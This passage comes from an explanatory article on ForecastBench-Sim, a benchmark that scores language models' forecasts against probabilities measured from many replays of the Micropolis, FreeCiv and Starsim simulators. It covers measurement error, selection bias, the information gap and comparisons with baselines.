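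To find the answers, the researchers restore the saved memory, give the random number generator a new seed and run the city forward. They do this 1,000 times. If a tornado strikes in 310 of the replays, its measured probability is 31%. For a numerical question, the 1,000 results form a distribution, and the researchers average the forecast's score over all the results.

Checking a surprising result requires reproducing the replay behind it. Lee and colleagues made this possible in Micropolis, which originally reseeded its random number generator from the computer's clock whenever it loaded a city.

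### FOCUS and the reruns of Civilization

The idea of scoring forecasts against reruns is almost a decade older than the benchmark. In August 2017, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, announced FOCUS, a programme on counterfactual forecasts, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different. After an intelligence failure, analysts often conclude that double-checking their assumptions would have prevented it, and these conclusions become advice for the future. IARPA's *Proposers Day Notification for Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* (2017) noted that there was little research on whether such conclusions are accurate. Since nobody can rerun real history, IARPA had hundreds of people make predictions about simulations.

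One of the simulations was Civilization V, a strategy game in which players found cities, fight wars and discover technologies. In FOCUS, the computer played every civilization. Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* describes a typical question. Forecasters received a 57-page world report on a 500-turn game in which the Inca became by far the strongest power. The forecasters had to estimate how the Inca would have done if the river around their capital had dried up at the start. The organizers could measure the answer by rerunning the game with that change.

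The forecasters weren't allowed to do the same. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who co-led the Good Judgment Project and also worked on FOCUS, said in a 2019 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*, that the rules prohibited machine learning and counterfactual experiments. This kept the teams as ignorant as real analysts, who have only the historical record. The teams could run 50 ordinary games, which gave them 300 civilizations to estimate base rates from.

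In the first round, 30 superforecasters answered 100 questions about four simulations, including a fictional pandemic. Quartz reports that they scored 0.6 standard deviations above a control group of students training to be intelligence analysts. A team from the research firm Raytheon BBN, which recruited members of the public and gave them a structured eight-step method, scored 0.37 above the control group. A third team did about as well as the students. No research paper had documented these results at the time. Scores in standard deviations compare the groups with each other but don't show how close their forecasts came to the measured truth.

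In *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (2021), Widmer, Summerville and colleagues later tested ten ways of combining the forecasts of three-person teams in the programme. The best method counted each member's earlier forecasts as well as the final ones, but it improved the score by only 0.0066.

As Quartz describes them, the FOCUS reruns measured the average effect of a change over many possible games, while the questions were about its effect in the game that the forecasters read about. If the Inca owed their success partly to lucky battles, for example, rerunning the game from the start with a dry river and new random numbers would take away that luck as well as the river. ForecastBench-Sim avoids this because its questions cover only events after the snapshot, so every replay has the same past. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers behind it, was a superforecaster in the first round of FOCUS.

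### One hidden future or a thousand replays

In the first version of ForecastBench-Sim, from June 2026, Lee and colleagues ran 11 games of FreeCiv, a free game modelled on Civilization, and gave forecasters a report on each game at turn 60. This produced 4,655 yes-or-no questions and 2,310 numerical ones about dates from turn 90 to turn 270, each resolved on a single hidden continuation of the game. Nobody had to wait months for the answers, but this version did not measure probabilities, because each outcome was still one draw, as in the real world.

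The large number of questions was also misleading, because each continuation determined the answers to about 420 of the yes-or-no questions. If a civilization lost an early war, that could affect the answers about its cities, treasury and rivals at every later date. By the formula for effective sample size, a correlation of just 0.05 between questions about the same continuation would make the 4,655 questions equivalent to about 210 independent ones.

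The June version included a useful check that other builders could copy. Some questions were about turn 60 itself, so the answers were already in the report. The nine models examined most closely got nearly all of these right, so misreading the report was probably not the main cause of their forecasting errors.

Lee and colleagues suggested replays as a future improvement. The November version introduced them, with 1,000 from every snapshot, and added two simulators.

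| | Micropolis | FreeCiv | Starsim |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it simulates | A city without a mayor | Five rival civilizations | An epidemic among 5,000 people |
| Main use | Rare events | Revealed facts | Interventions |
| Worlds | 15 cities, two snapshots each | 8 games | 4 epidemics |
| Snapshot | Game years 20 and 30 | Turn 60 | Day 20 |
| Forecast dates | 3, 5, 7 and 10 years later | Turns 90, 120, 150, 180 and 210 | Days 40 and 60 |
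| Yes-or-no questions | 3,000 | 1,100, plus 400 with a revealed fact | 24, left out of the main results |
| Numerical questions | 600 | 300 | 8, plus 24 with vaccination |

Micropolis is well suited to studying rare events because it has many kinds of disaster. Some strike at a fixed rate, others become more likely as the city changes, and others can happen only after some quantity passes a threshold. A ten-year replay also takes only about 0.11 seconds on one processor core, so 1,000 replays from each of the 30 snapshots take under an hour.

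FreeCiv is much slower, at roughly 13 minutes per replay. Its 8,000 replays took about three hours on 27 cloud machines that ran 600 at a time, and the saved games fill 92 gigabytes. From these replays, the researchers generated 23,241 candidate yes-or-no questions with measured probabilities. They chose 750 with probabilities spread evenly between 5% and 95%, 300 tail questions and 50 about nearly certain events. Organizers of a real-world tournament couldn't choose questions this way because they wouldn't know the probabilities.

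Starsim simulates individual people who each meet about six others a day. Those who catch the disease stay infectious for ten days on average and then become immune. The four epidemics differ only in how easily the disease spreads. By day 20, the disease has infected 431 people in the slowest epidemic and 3,994 in the fastest.

### How accurate the measured probability is

A measured probability still contains some luck. Let p be the latent probability, as before, and let q be the share of N replays in which the event happens. Each replay is an independent draw that produces the event with probability p. On average q therefore equals p, and its variance is p(1 − p)/N. Write q = p + e, where e is the measurement error. The squared gap between a forecast f and the measured probability is

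(f − q)² = (f − p)² − 2(f − p)e + e².

The middle term averages zero, because the forecaster has no way of knowing e. The last term averages p(1 − p)/N, the variance of q. The expected squared gap is therefore

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)/N.

A real-world outcome corresponds to a single replay of the simulation, or N = 1. In that case, q is the realized outcome, and this formula becomes the earlier one for the expected Brier score.

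| Replays | Largest added term | Typical error in q when p is 50% | Typical error in q when p is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 50 points | 10 points |
| 10 | 0.025 | 16 points | 3 points |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 5 points | 1 point |
| 1,000 | 0.00025 | 1.6 points | 0.3 points |

At 1,000 replays, the added term is at most 0.00025, the squared error of a forecast that is off by 1.6 percentage points. An evaluator can remove it by subtracting q(1 − q)/(N − 1), the correction that Ferro and Fricker use for calibration bins. For the log score, the added term is about 1/(2N), or 0.0005, unless the event is very rare.

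When an evaluator compares two forecasters on the same question, the added term cancels, and the remaining noise from luck shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. It took about 660 real outcomes to distinguish a forecast of 60% from a correct forecast of 70%. With 1,000 replays of a single question, an evaluator can tell which forecaster was closer on it.

Replaying the same world many times can't show which forecaster is better in general, because someone who is closer on one question may be further off on the next. Suppose two forecasters are typically 10 points apart on events with a latent probability of 70%, and the gap between their squared errors has a standard deviation of 0.02 across questions. Going from 100 replays to 1,000 lowers the total standard deviation of the measured gap on one question only from 0.022 to 0.020. Asking about ten times as many independent worlds would cut the standard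 error of the average gap to less than a third of its previous value.

For ordinary yes-or-no questions, about 100 replays per world are therefore enough, and extra computing time is better used to create new worlds. At 100 replays each, the 8,000 FreeCiv replays could have covered 80 games instead of eight, although playing each new game to turn 60 would also take some time. Running 1,000 replays per world is mainly useful for rare events and revealed facts.

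### Events that 1,000 replays can miss

If an event has a latent probability of 0.001, the chance that it never happens in 1,000 replays is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. ForecastBench-Sim's tail set includes only questions with a measured probability above zero, so it would leave out the event in that case.

Dropping these questions also biases the measured probabilities of the remaining ones upward. When an event with a latent probability of 0.001 appears in the replays, its measured probability averages about 0.0016. An event with a 1 in 10,000 chance appears less than 10% of the time, and when it does, its measured probability is at least ten times too high. A forecaster who gave the correct probability would appear to have underestimated the risk.

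About a tenth or more of FreeCiv's 300 tail questions have a measured probability of 0.001, meaning the event happened in exactly one replay. The 95% interval for the latent probability of such an event runs from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180.

In Micropolis, 826 of the 3,000 yes-or-no questions have a measured probability of zero. Some of these events may be impossible, such as a meltdown in a city without a nuclear plant. Others may be rare, since an event with a probability of up to about 0.3% could plausibly never happen in 1,000 replays. Lee and colleagues left these questions out of the tail set but also scored all 3,000 questions as a check.

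Evaluators can avoid the selection bias by choosing the tail questions with one batch of replays and measuring their probabilities with a separate batch. If chance made an event look too likely in the first batch, the second still gives an unbiased estimate of its probability, even if that estimate is zero.

Very small probabilities take more replays to measure precisely. Measuring a probability of 0.001 with a standard error of 0.0001 takes about 100,000 replays. That would take about three hours on one core for a Micropolis snapshot, but more than 12 days on the same 27 machines for the eight FreeCiv games.

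### Measuring the effect of news and of interventions

Researchers can also use replays to score conditional forecasts. In FreeCiv, a model first forecasts a question from the world report alone. The researchers then reveal one fact about turns 61 to 90, such as that two civilizations went to war, and ask the same question again. To measure the true probability for the second forecast, they take only the replays in which that fact is true and calculate the share where the answer is "yes". If the war began in 200 replays and the answer is "yes" in 120 of them, the measured probability is 60%.

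Only some of the 1,000 replays can be used to estimate this true probability, so the estimate is less precise. Lee and colleagues required at least 100 usable replays. With exactly 100, the estimate of a probability near 50% has a typical error of 5 percentage points, and the largest added term in the Brier score is 0.0025, as in the table above.

This error also makes it hard to tell whether a fact matters, because chance alone can easily change the measured probability by 5 points when only 100 replays qualify. The researchers included some facts about civilizations that were irrelevant to the question, to test whether models would ignore them. Of the 400 combinations of question and fact, 174 change the measured probability by less than 3 points and 63 by 15 or more.

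The replays in which an event happens show how a forecaster should respond to news of it, but not how much the event itself changed the outcome. Suppose a civilization loses three cities by turn 90. In many of the replays where this happens, it may have been fighting a strong neighbour and would have been in trouble even if it had kept those cities. To measure the harm done by the loss itself, an evaluator would have to edit the saved game to remove three cities and replay it from there.

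The June version edited saved games in this way, either changing a civilization's government to a republic or adding 500 gold to its treasury. It then scored forecasts against the outcome in the edited game. The November version instead uses a vaccination campaign in Starsim and measures its results with 1,000 replays. It runs each epidemic from the same saved state on day 20 under four conditions: no vaccine, or 25%, 50% or 90% of people vaccinated on day 21. The vaccine lowers the chance of infection at each exposure by 95%.

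The four versions of each replay start with the same random seeds. This reduces the effect of chance on the differences between them, much as having two forecasters answer the same questions does for the difference between their scores. It matters mainly for measuring how many infections the vaccine prevents. The benchmark's questions are about the number of new infections under vaccination, so a forecaster who understands the vaccine perfectly can still score badly by misjudging the epidemic. An evaluator who wants to test knowledge of the vaccine's effect should ask how many infections it prevents.

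Small details of the intervention also affect the correct forecast. In Starsim, people who have already caught the disease are as likely to get the vaccine as anyone else. In the fastest epidemic, about 80% of people have been infected by day 20, so about four in five doses go to people who can no longer benefit. A forecaster who assumed that only uninfected people would get the vaccine would be predicting the effect of a different intervention.

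### Faults that more replays cannot fix

A simulation removes most of the recording errors that affect real questions, but the builders still have to count events correctly. In Micropolis, for example, a plane crash produces one message about a plane and another about a helicopter, and the researchers count only the plane message. For FreeCiv, they extracted about six million values from the saved games in two independent ways and found no mismatch.

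Choosing which replays to keep can introduce a less obvious error. Five FreeCiv replays stopped because of a program failure, and the researchers replaced them with new ones. This could bias the measured probabilities if a rare event in the game caused the failure. But no game had more than two such failures, so any effect on its ordinary measured probabilities is tiny.

Two other replays caused a bigger problem. The software records each game through one of the five civilizations, and in these two replays that civilization died out before turn 210. The researchers replaced both with replays in which it survived. As a result, the measured probability that this civilization dies out is exactly zero in those two games, even though it died out once in each game's original replays. A question about whether it dies out could therefore never enter the tail set.

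Lee and colleagues point out that replacing one replay changes an ordinary measured probability by at most 0.001. If the probability is conditioned on a revealed fact that is true in only 100 replays, the change can be up to 0.01. They have not determined whether this affected any scores.

They also dropped a game because the observing civilization died out in 3.1% of its replays. If they had kept the game and replaced those replays, the measured risk of elimination would have fallen from 3.1% to zero. But dropping the game biases the benchmark toward games in which that civilization is safe. It would be better to keep such replays and record the elimination as an outcome. If the software can't do that, the evaluator should withdraw every question that the elimination could affect.

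The most serious fault was in Starsim, where the researchers originally did not replay a saved state. They ran each epidemic 300 times from day 0 and based the world report on the run whose total infections on day 20 were closest to the median. They then pooled all the runs whose totals were within 15% of that run's total and treated them as its possible futures. For the slowest epidemic, the report gave a total of 431 infections, but the 131 pooled runs could have had anywhere from about 366 to 496.

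Runs with the same total can differ in how many people are still infectious, and so in how fast the disease spreads next. The pooled truth therefore described a mixture of epidemics, while the question was about one specific epidemic. Stricter matching would not have helped, because no other run matched the whole report exactly.

Lee and colleagues later recomputed the truths for the numerical questions. For each of the four epidemics, they saved the complete state of the displayed run on day 20, including who was infected and when each infected person would recover. They then ran 1,000 continuations from that state at each of the four vaccination levels, for 16,000 runs in total. They reused the forecasts already collected, and they fixed the number of runs and the analysis rules before looking at the new scores. This mattered because they had already seen how the models scored under the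 old truths and could otherwise have chosen a repair that gave results they liked.

They did not repair the 24 yes-or-no questions, all about whether one region would have more infections than another. For these, the old method compared every pooled run of one region with every pooled run of the other. In one case this gave 58,580 comparisons from only 492 regional runs, so the comparisons were far less informative than 58,580 independent replays would have been.

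Simple automatic checks can catch some of these mistakes before anyone makes a forecast. An early version of the Starsim code started vaccinations on day 0 instead of day 21, an error the researchers corrected before any of the runs they reported. When they recomputed the truths, they checked when the vaccinations happened and who received them. They also checked that the history before the snapshot was the same at every vaccination level, and that there were never fewer new infections by day 60 than by day 40.

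## Reading scores computed against simulated truth

Lee and colleagues gave 24 language models the same world reports and questions, then scored their forecasts against probabilities measured from replays. Luck in the outcomes doesn't affect these scores, but a model with good judgement can still score badly. The report may leave out important information, or the way the evaluator chose the questions may make a sensible forecast look wrong.

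### How the models did against simple baselines

An excess score is hard to judge without a baseline for comparison. For yes-or-no questions, the baseline is a base-rate forecast. For example, the baseline for whether a tornado will strike the city of Bruce within five years ignores the report on Bruce and averages the measured probabilities for the same question in the other 14 cities. For numerical questions, the baseline starts from the current value and adds the changes that occurred in the replays of other worlds. For questions with a revealed fact or a vaccination campaign, the baseline ignores the fact or the vaccine.

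| Questions | Score | Best model | Average model | Baseline | Models better than the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropolis, mid-range | Excess Brier | 0.043 | 0.066 | 0.071 | 17 of 24 |
| Micropolis, tail | Excess bits | 0.048 | 0.142 | 0.124 | 16 of 24 |
| Micropolis, numerical | Excess CRPS | 0.027 | 0.039 | 0.037 | 11 of 24 |
| FreeCiv, mid-range | Excess Brier | 0.103 | 0.141 | 0.074 | 0 of 24 |
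| FreeCiv, tail | Excess bits | 0.151 | 0.332 | 0.268 | 9 of 24 |
| FreeCiv, numerical | Excess CRPS | 0.402 | 0.648 | 0.070 | 0 of 24 |
| FreeCiv, after a revealed fact | Excess Brier | 0.089 | 0.119 | 0.064 | 0 of 24 |
| Starsim, no vaccine | Excess CRPS | 0.227 | 1.09 | 1.68 | 19 of 24 |
| Starsim, with vaccine | Excess CRPS | 0.178 | 0.70 | 2.86 | 23 of 23 |

Lower scores are better throughout. Mid-range questions have measured probabilities between 5% and 95%. Each simulator divides the CRPS by its own scale, so CRPS values can't be compared between simulators.

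OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored best on Micropolis's mid-range questions. Its excess Brier score of 0.043 corresponds to a typical error of 21 percentage points, compared with 27 for the base rate. The seven models that scored worse than the base rate were among the less capable ones.

In FreeCiv, the models' mid-range forecasts had a correlation of only 0.19 with the measured probabilities, and no single model had one above 0.27. The base rate had a correlation of 0.47. A constant forecast of 50% would also have beaten all 24 models, with a score of 0.075. Every model's forecasts were too low on average, but this accounts for only 0.041 of the average score of 0.141. The remaining 0.100 is still worse than 0.075, because the forecasts varied a lot from question to question without following the truth. The models did much better at forecasting which of two civilizations would be ahead, with no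 overall bias and a correlation of 0.48 with the truth.

The models' numerical forecasts for FreeCiv were worse still. Their ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile should have contained about 90% of the replay results, but held only 22% to 77%, depending on the model. Most quantities in the game grow strongly after turn 60, when civilizations have hardly begun to capture cities or build wonders. The baseline has a large advantage because the replays of other games show this growth directly.

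Starsim's second, stronger baseline is a standard epidemic equation that uses only numbers printed in the report. Each day, new infections equal six contacts times the chance of infection per contact, the number of infectious people, and the share of the population never infected, while a tenth of the infectious people recover. In the slowest epidemic, the chance per contact is 3%, and on day 20 there are 327 infectious people and 4,569 who have never been infected. The equation gives about 54 new infections and 33 recoveries for the next day, and repeating the calculation gives the total for day 40 or 60.

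This forecast is a single number with no uncertainty range, yet it comes within 12% of the true median on every question without a vaccine. It scored 0.414, and only 7 of the 24 models beat it. The models did take the vaccine into account when a question included a vaccination campaign, since all 23 with complete answers beat the baseline that ignores the vaccine, and 22 of them beat their own no-vaccine forecasts.

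More capable models generally scored better. Lee and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many public benchmarks. Its rank correlation with accuracy was 0.75 to 0.82 in Micropolis, 0.67 to 0.75 in Starsim, and 0.18 to 0.59 in FreeCiv. Six months earlier, however, *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) had reported that more capable models gave worse probability distributions for series that grow faster and faster and may suddenly change course. The November averages cover many kinds of question, so they don't rule out that this weakness persists.

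### The models were not trying very hard

Lee and colleagues requested each model's lowest supported reasoning setting. Four models got a budget of 1,024 tokens (a token is a short piece of text), and four offered no control. Effort still varied between models. In Starsim, eight models used no reasoning tokens, while DeepSeek V4 Flash used about 18,000 per call despite the request. In Micropolis, the models also had to answer 50 yes-or-no questions in one reply.

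In a small check, seven models answered 200 of FreeCiv's mid-range questions at the next higher reasoning level. Five improved, but the largest improvement in excess Brier score was 0.022, and all seven still did worse than a constant forecast of 50%. The number of questions per prompt also changed, so the check doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. It suggests that slightly more reasoning wouldn't improve the FreeCiv results much, but it can't show how models would do with hours of work or with tools.

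The results therefore provide little evidence about the best AI forecasting systems. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the systems that match top human forecasters are usually specialized systems that forecasting companies build around a general model. The November results also include no human forecasters, although the June version of Lee and colleagues included a pilot with human forecasters.

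### Why rare events need excess bits

The Brier score barely distinguishes between forecasts of rare events. If the true probability and the forecast are both between 0 and 5%, the excess Brier score can't be more than 0.0025. As with the earthquake forecasts, the Brier score can also give a better score to the more dangerous mistake. Suppose a nuclear plant has a 2% chance of melting down, and one forecaster says 5% while another says 0.1%. Their excess Brier scores are 0.0009 and 0.0004, so the second forecaster looks better, even though she puts the risk at a twentieth of its true value.

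*Excess bits* are the excess log score, calculated with base-2 instead of natural logarithms. The forecast of 5% now scores 0.018 bits and the forecast of 0.1% scores 0.059, more than three times as much. Overestimates are penalized too, and a forecast of 20% when the true probability is 2% scores 0.22 bits. That is less than the average model's 0.33 on FreeCiv's tail questions.

Lee and colleagues treat any forecast below 0.1% as 0.1%, which prevents infinite penalties. In Micropolis, the prompt told the models that they would be scored with the Brier score, but a different rule was used. An honest forecaster would give the same answer under either rule, but nobody has tested whether these models do.

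### Updating after a revealed fact

In the 400 FreeCiv cases with a revealed fact, the models usually moved their forecasts in the right direction. They did so 86% to 94% of the time in the 185 cases where the fact changed the true probability by more than 5 points. But the size of the change was often wrong, with forecasts moving by 18 points on average while the measured probabilities moved by only 7. Shrinking every update by the same factor wouldn't fix this, because the updates were erratic and not simply too big. When Lee and colleagues averaged the models' updates in each case, the averages followed the true changes roughly one for one, but with a great deal of scatter.

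Some of that movement might have been random variation from asking twice. To check, the researchers repeated 100 of the cases but told the models only that the game had continued and there was no new information. Forecasts moved by 2.7 points on average, compared with 18.7 points when the models learned a fact in the same cases, so the facts clearly caused most of the movement.

Updating made forecasts worse on average when the fact and the question concerned the same quantity. For instance, a model might be told that a civilization had lost three cities and then asked to forecast how many it would have later. In the 56 cases of this kind, the average excess Brier score rose by 0.053, and 23 of the 24 models got worse. In the other 344 cases, the average fell by 0.006.

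A worse score after an update doesn't prove that the update was wrong, because the score also depends on the first forecast. Suppose a new fact lowers an event's true probability from 50% to 45%, and a model's first forecast was 30%. If the model correctly lowers its forecast by 5 points, to 25%, its squared error measured against 45% rises from 0.0225 to 0.04. A bad update can also improve the score if it happens to offset the error in the first forecast.

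On these questions, the models would have gained more from better unconditional forecasts than from better updating on the fact, even though Alexander lists conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges for AI forecasting. A forecaster who knew each event's true unconditional probability and ignored the fact would have scored 0.015, while the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 0.089.

### The information gap

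The measured probability depends on everything in the saved state, while the models received only a report. FreeCiv's report, for example, omits the map and the technology each civilization is researching. Many different saved states could have produced the same report.

Let q be the measured probability. With 1,000 replays, it is close enough to the latent probability to ignore the difference. Let r be the average of q over all the saved states that fit the report, weighted by how often each would arise. This is the best forecast the report allows. To find the expected excess Brier score of a forecast f, write its error as

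f − q = (f − r) + (r − q).

Squaring gives (f − r)² + 2(f − r)(r − q) + (r − q)². Over the states that fit the report, the middle term averages zero, because r is the average of q. The last term averages to the variance of q. Therefore

expected excess = (f − r)² + variance of q given the report.

The first term is the forecaster's error. The second is the information gap, which no reader of the report can reduce. The outsider forecasting the committee's rate decision faced the same kind of gap.

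Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance in half of all cities and an 18% chance in the other half, and nothing in the report shows which kind a city is. The right forecast is then 10% for every city. The variance of the true chance q is 0.08² = 0.0064, so even a perfect reader of the report has an expected excess score of 0.0064.

If a second forecaster g reads the same report, the variance is the same for both and cancels when we subtract:

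expected difference = (f − r)² − (g − r)².

A forecaster who says 5% here has an expected excess of 0.0025 + 0.0064 = 0.0089, so the forecaster who says 10% is ahead by 0.0025, the same lead as if there were no information gap. The log score and the CRPS split in the same way. Comparisons between models that read the same reports are therefore fair on average, even when nobody knows the gap's size.

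The cancellation holds only on average over many worlds. The forecast of 5% beats the forecast of 10% by 0.0055 in a city where the chance is 2%, but loses by 0.0105 in a city where the chance is 18%. With one city, the worse forecaster scores better half the time, however many replays the evaluator runs. With eight independent worlds, the number of games in FreeCiv, that still happens 14% of the time.

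The best reader's expected score is also an upper limit on the information gap, because no reader of the report can have an expected score below the gap. In Micropolis, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.043 on mid-range questions, so the gap there is probably no more than about 0.043. Meta's Llama 4 Scout scored 0.076, of which at least 0.033 was therefore avoidable. In Starsim, the epidemic equation shows that a score of 0.414 was possible from the report alone, so missing information doesn't explain why 17 models scored worse than that. These limits are approximate, because they come from few worlds and luck probably lowered the best of the 24 models' scores a little.

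In FreeCiv, the best model's score shows only that the gap is at most about 0.103. The base rate's score of 0.074 doesn't lower this limit, because the base rate is computed from replays of seven other games, which the models never saw, and not from the report. The models may therefore have scored worse than the base rate partly because they hadn't seen how such games develop. An evaluator could test this by putting the results of other games in the prompt.

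Another way to study the gap is to change the report, which Lee and colleagues did for Micropolis's numerical questions, using younger versions of the cities. The average excess CRPS was 0.065 when the report included a detailed history of the city and 0.115 when it didn't. One row of history per year worked as well as one per month, but keeping only the last two yearly rows was no better than having no history.

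### The selection trap

Suppose an evaluator wants to test forecasts of rare events and keeps only the questions whose measured probability is at most 5%. In the example above, this removes every city with an 18% chance. The right forecast is still 10%, because the report hasn't changed and the forecaster doesn't know about the selection. But the remaining questions all have a true probability of 2%, so the right forecast looks five times too high.

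| Forecast | Excess bits, cities at 2% | Excess bits, cities at 18% | Average over all cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (right) | 0.074 | 0.043 | 0.058 |
| 2% | 0 | 0.360 | 0.180 |

A forecaster who always says 2% gets a perfect score on the selected questions, but does three times as badly over all the cities as the one who says 10%.

This resembles the forecaster's dilemma, in which scoring only the disasters that happened rewards people for exaggerating risk. Lee and colleagues avoided that problem by choosing questions by their measured probability, before drawing any outcome. But forecasters can't see the measured probability either, so selecting on it also distorts the scores, here by rewarding people for understating risk. Selection doesn't distort the scores if it uses only things the forecaster can see, such as the wording of the question or the date.

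Spreading the true probabilities evenly has a similar effect, and Lee and colleagues work out a simple case. Suppose the report says nothing useful and events have an average probability q̄, so the best forecast is q̄ every time. If the evaluator picks questions so that the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this forecaster has an expected excess Brier score of

1/12 + (q̄ − 1/2)².

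For q̄ = 20%, that is 0.173, while a constant forecast of 50% gets 0.083. The FreeCiv mid-range questions come from such an even spread, which helps explain why a constant 50% did so well, but it doesn't fully explain why the models did worse. When Lee and colleagues gave more weight to the kinds of question their selection had underrepresented, the constant forecast's score worsened from 0.075 to 0.096, but it still beat all 24 models.

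### Do the models overestimate rare events?

On the tail questions, every model's average forecast was too high. In Micropolis, the averages ranged from 5% to 30%, against a true average of 1.5%. In FreeCiv, they ranged from 13% to 34%, against 2%. This doesn't necessarily mean that language models exaggerate unlikely dangers.

The selection trap could produce much of this pattern. FreeCiv's base rate is an average of what happened in other games, so it has no tendency to exaggerate. Yet it averages 17% on the tail questions, compared with 21% for the models. Most of the apparent exaggeration therefore also shows up in a forecast that merely lacks information about the particular game.

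The models also underestimated likely events. On the mid-range questions, their forecasts averaged 31% against a true 50%, and on 50 nearly certain events, all of them did worse than a constant forecast of 50%. Forecasts that barely track the true probabilities will be too high when the evaluator selects questions with low probabilities and too low when the probabilities are high.

Ranking models by their scores on FreeCiv's tail questions mostly rewards low forecasts in general. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 came first of 24 on the tail questions and 22nd on the mid-range ones. Google's Gemini 3 Flash came 18th on the tail questions and first on the mid-range ones. Across all the models, the two rankings correlate at −0.70. An insurer who picked a model from the tail ranking might get one that also gives likely events probabilities that are far too low.

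Missing information can't be the whole explanation, though. All the models read the same reports, so when one averages 5% and another 30% on the same Micropolis questions, at least one of them is far from the best forecast the reports allow. The more capable models tended to give the lower forecasts. They also scored better across all 3,000 Micropolis questions, where low forecasts have no built-in advantage. This suggests that at least some of the weaker models exaggerated.

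The number of questions per prompt also affected the forecasts when eight models answered questions about five cities. Their forecasts on tail questions were 15.1 points too high on average with one question per prompt and 7.2 points too high with 50. The report was the same in both formats, so the best forecast was too, and the models must have missed it by about 4 points or more in at least one format. Some of the difference seems to come from models copying the example answer in the instructions, 0.65. GPT-5 Mini gave exactly that answer to almost a quarter of the questions asked one at a time.

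The simplest way to separate bias from missing information is to use all 3,000 Micropolis questions, including those with a measured probability of zero. Over that full set, an unbiased forecaster's average forecast should match the average measured probability, and the events given about 10% should have an average measured probability of about 10%. In the example of the two kinds of city, the right forecast passes both tests and a forecast of 15% fails them. Lee and colleagues have released the forecasts and the measured probabilities, so anyone can run both tests.

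A second test would use disasters that strike at a fixed rate regardless of the city's state. For these, the saved state contains no useful information that is missing from the report. If a model forecasts 20% when the rate implies 2%, the cause is either bias or a lack of knowledge of the game's rules, and giving the model the rate would show which. Lee and colleagues tested the models' knowledge of Micropolis with 206 true-or-false statements. Among equally capable models, those that scored higher on this quiz forecast mid-range events better (a correlation of 0.59) but tail events hardly any better (0.12). This is evidence against lack of knowledge as the main cause, but it is weak because it comes from one quiz and 24 models.

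The most informative test would estimate r itself. Micropolis is fast enough to generate thousands of new cities, and a statistical model could learn from them how often each event follows a given kind of report. Its forecasts would approximate the best possible forecasts from the report. If they were near 10% on the tail questions, a language model's forecast of 10% would not be an error.

### What a thousand replays leave uncertain

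The benchmark has only 27 worlds (15 cities, 8 games and 4 epidemics), however many replays the researchers run. In FreeCiv, for example, revealing facts to the models led to an average loss of 0.002. Resampling the replays gives a 95% interval from a loss of 0.004 to about zero. Resampling the eight games gives one about six times as wide, from a loss of 0.016 to a gain of 0.009. A reader who saw only the first interval might conclude that the facts hurt the models slightly, when the data are insufficient to determine whether they helped or hurt.

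The overall ranking of the models seems fairly safe from this problem. Lee and colleagues repeatedly split the worlds into two halves and ranked the models on each half, combining all the question sets. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.94, or 0.85 for FreeCiv alone. Both halves come from the same three simulators, so this doesn't show that the ranking would hold in a fourth. When the researchers ranked the models on two simulators and compared that ranking with the one from the third, the correlation was about 0.8.

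The choice of models adds uncertainty to any claim about capability. In Starsim, the correlation between capability and accuracy under vaccination was 0.67. Resampling the replays barely changed it (0.67 to 0.68), but resampling the models gave an interval from 0.34 to 0.85.

Conclusions also depend on the mix of questions. No model beat a constant forecast of 50% on FreeCiv's 750 mid-range questions, but nine did on all 1,100 yes-or-no questions. A few subjects can also have an outsized effect on a score. Questions about forms of government, peace treaties and the completion of wonders made up 63 of the 300 tail questions but 36% of the total loss. An evaluator with a particular use in mind should recompute the scores with weights that suit it.

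Finally, most of the forecasts are single answers, because each model answered each Micropolis and FreeCiv prompt only once. In Starsim, the researchers planned three answers per numerical question and scored the median. Some models would probably answer differently a second time. When told that there was no new information, GPT-5.5 repeated its earlier forecast in 96% of cases. Moonshot's Kimi K2 did so in 2%, and its forecasts moved by 8 points on average. Changing the prompt also changed the rankings. One model moved 14 places on the tail questions between the one-question and grouped versions of FreeCiv. Repeating every prompt several times would show how much of a model's rank is due to chance. This would be cheap, since all the Micropolis forecasts from 24 models cost about $32.

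## Deciding between real outcomes and simulated truth

Asking the models again would make their simulator scores more precise, but those scores would still only measure how well they forecast events in simulated cities and wars. Most evaluators want to know how well a system forecasts real elections, prices or epidemics. Real outcomes measure that skill directly but involve a lot of luck, which replays almost eliminate by measuring a related skill instead. Whether real outcomes or replays rank systems better depends on how many real questions have resolved and how closely the two skills are related.

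### How many real questions a simulation is worth

Suppose forecasters' true average Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.01, and luck adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.092 to each forecaster's score on each question, measured against a common reference forecast. Both numbers are illustrative assumptions. The second is the standard deviation of the difference between the Brier scores of a 60% forecast and a 70% forecast when the true probability is 70%.

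Over n independent questions, the noise in the average shrinks to 0.092/√n. Luck is unrelated to skill, so the correlation between measured and true scores is the standard deviation of the true scores divided by that of the measured ones:

0.01/√(0.01² + 0.092²/n).

This is 0.74 for a tournament of 100 questions and 0.96 for one of 1,000.

A simulation with enough worlds and replays has almost no such noise. Its correlation with real skill is then the correlation between the two skills, which we can call the carry-over, r. The simulation is a better guide than the 100-question tournament only if r is above 0.74, and better than the 1,000-question one only if r is above 0.96. Setting the formula equal to r and solving for n gives the number of real questions that would do as well:

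n = (0.092/0.01)² × r²/(1 − r²).

| Carry-over | Equivalent number of real questions |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 16 |
| 0.6 | 48 |
| 0.7 | 81 |
| 0.8 | 150 |
| 0.9 | 360 |
| 0.95 | 780 |

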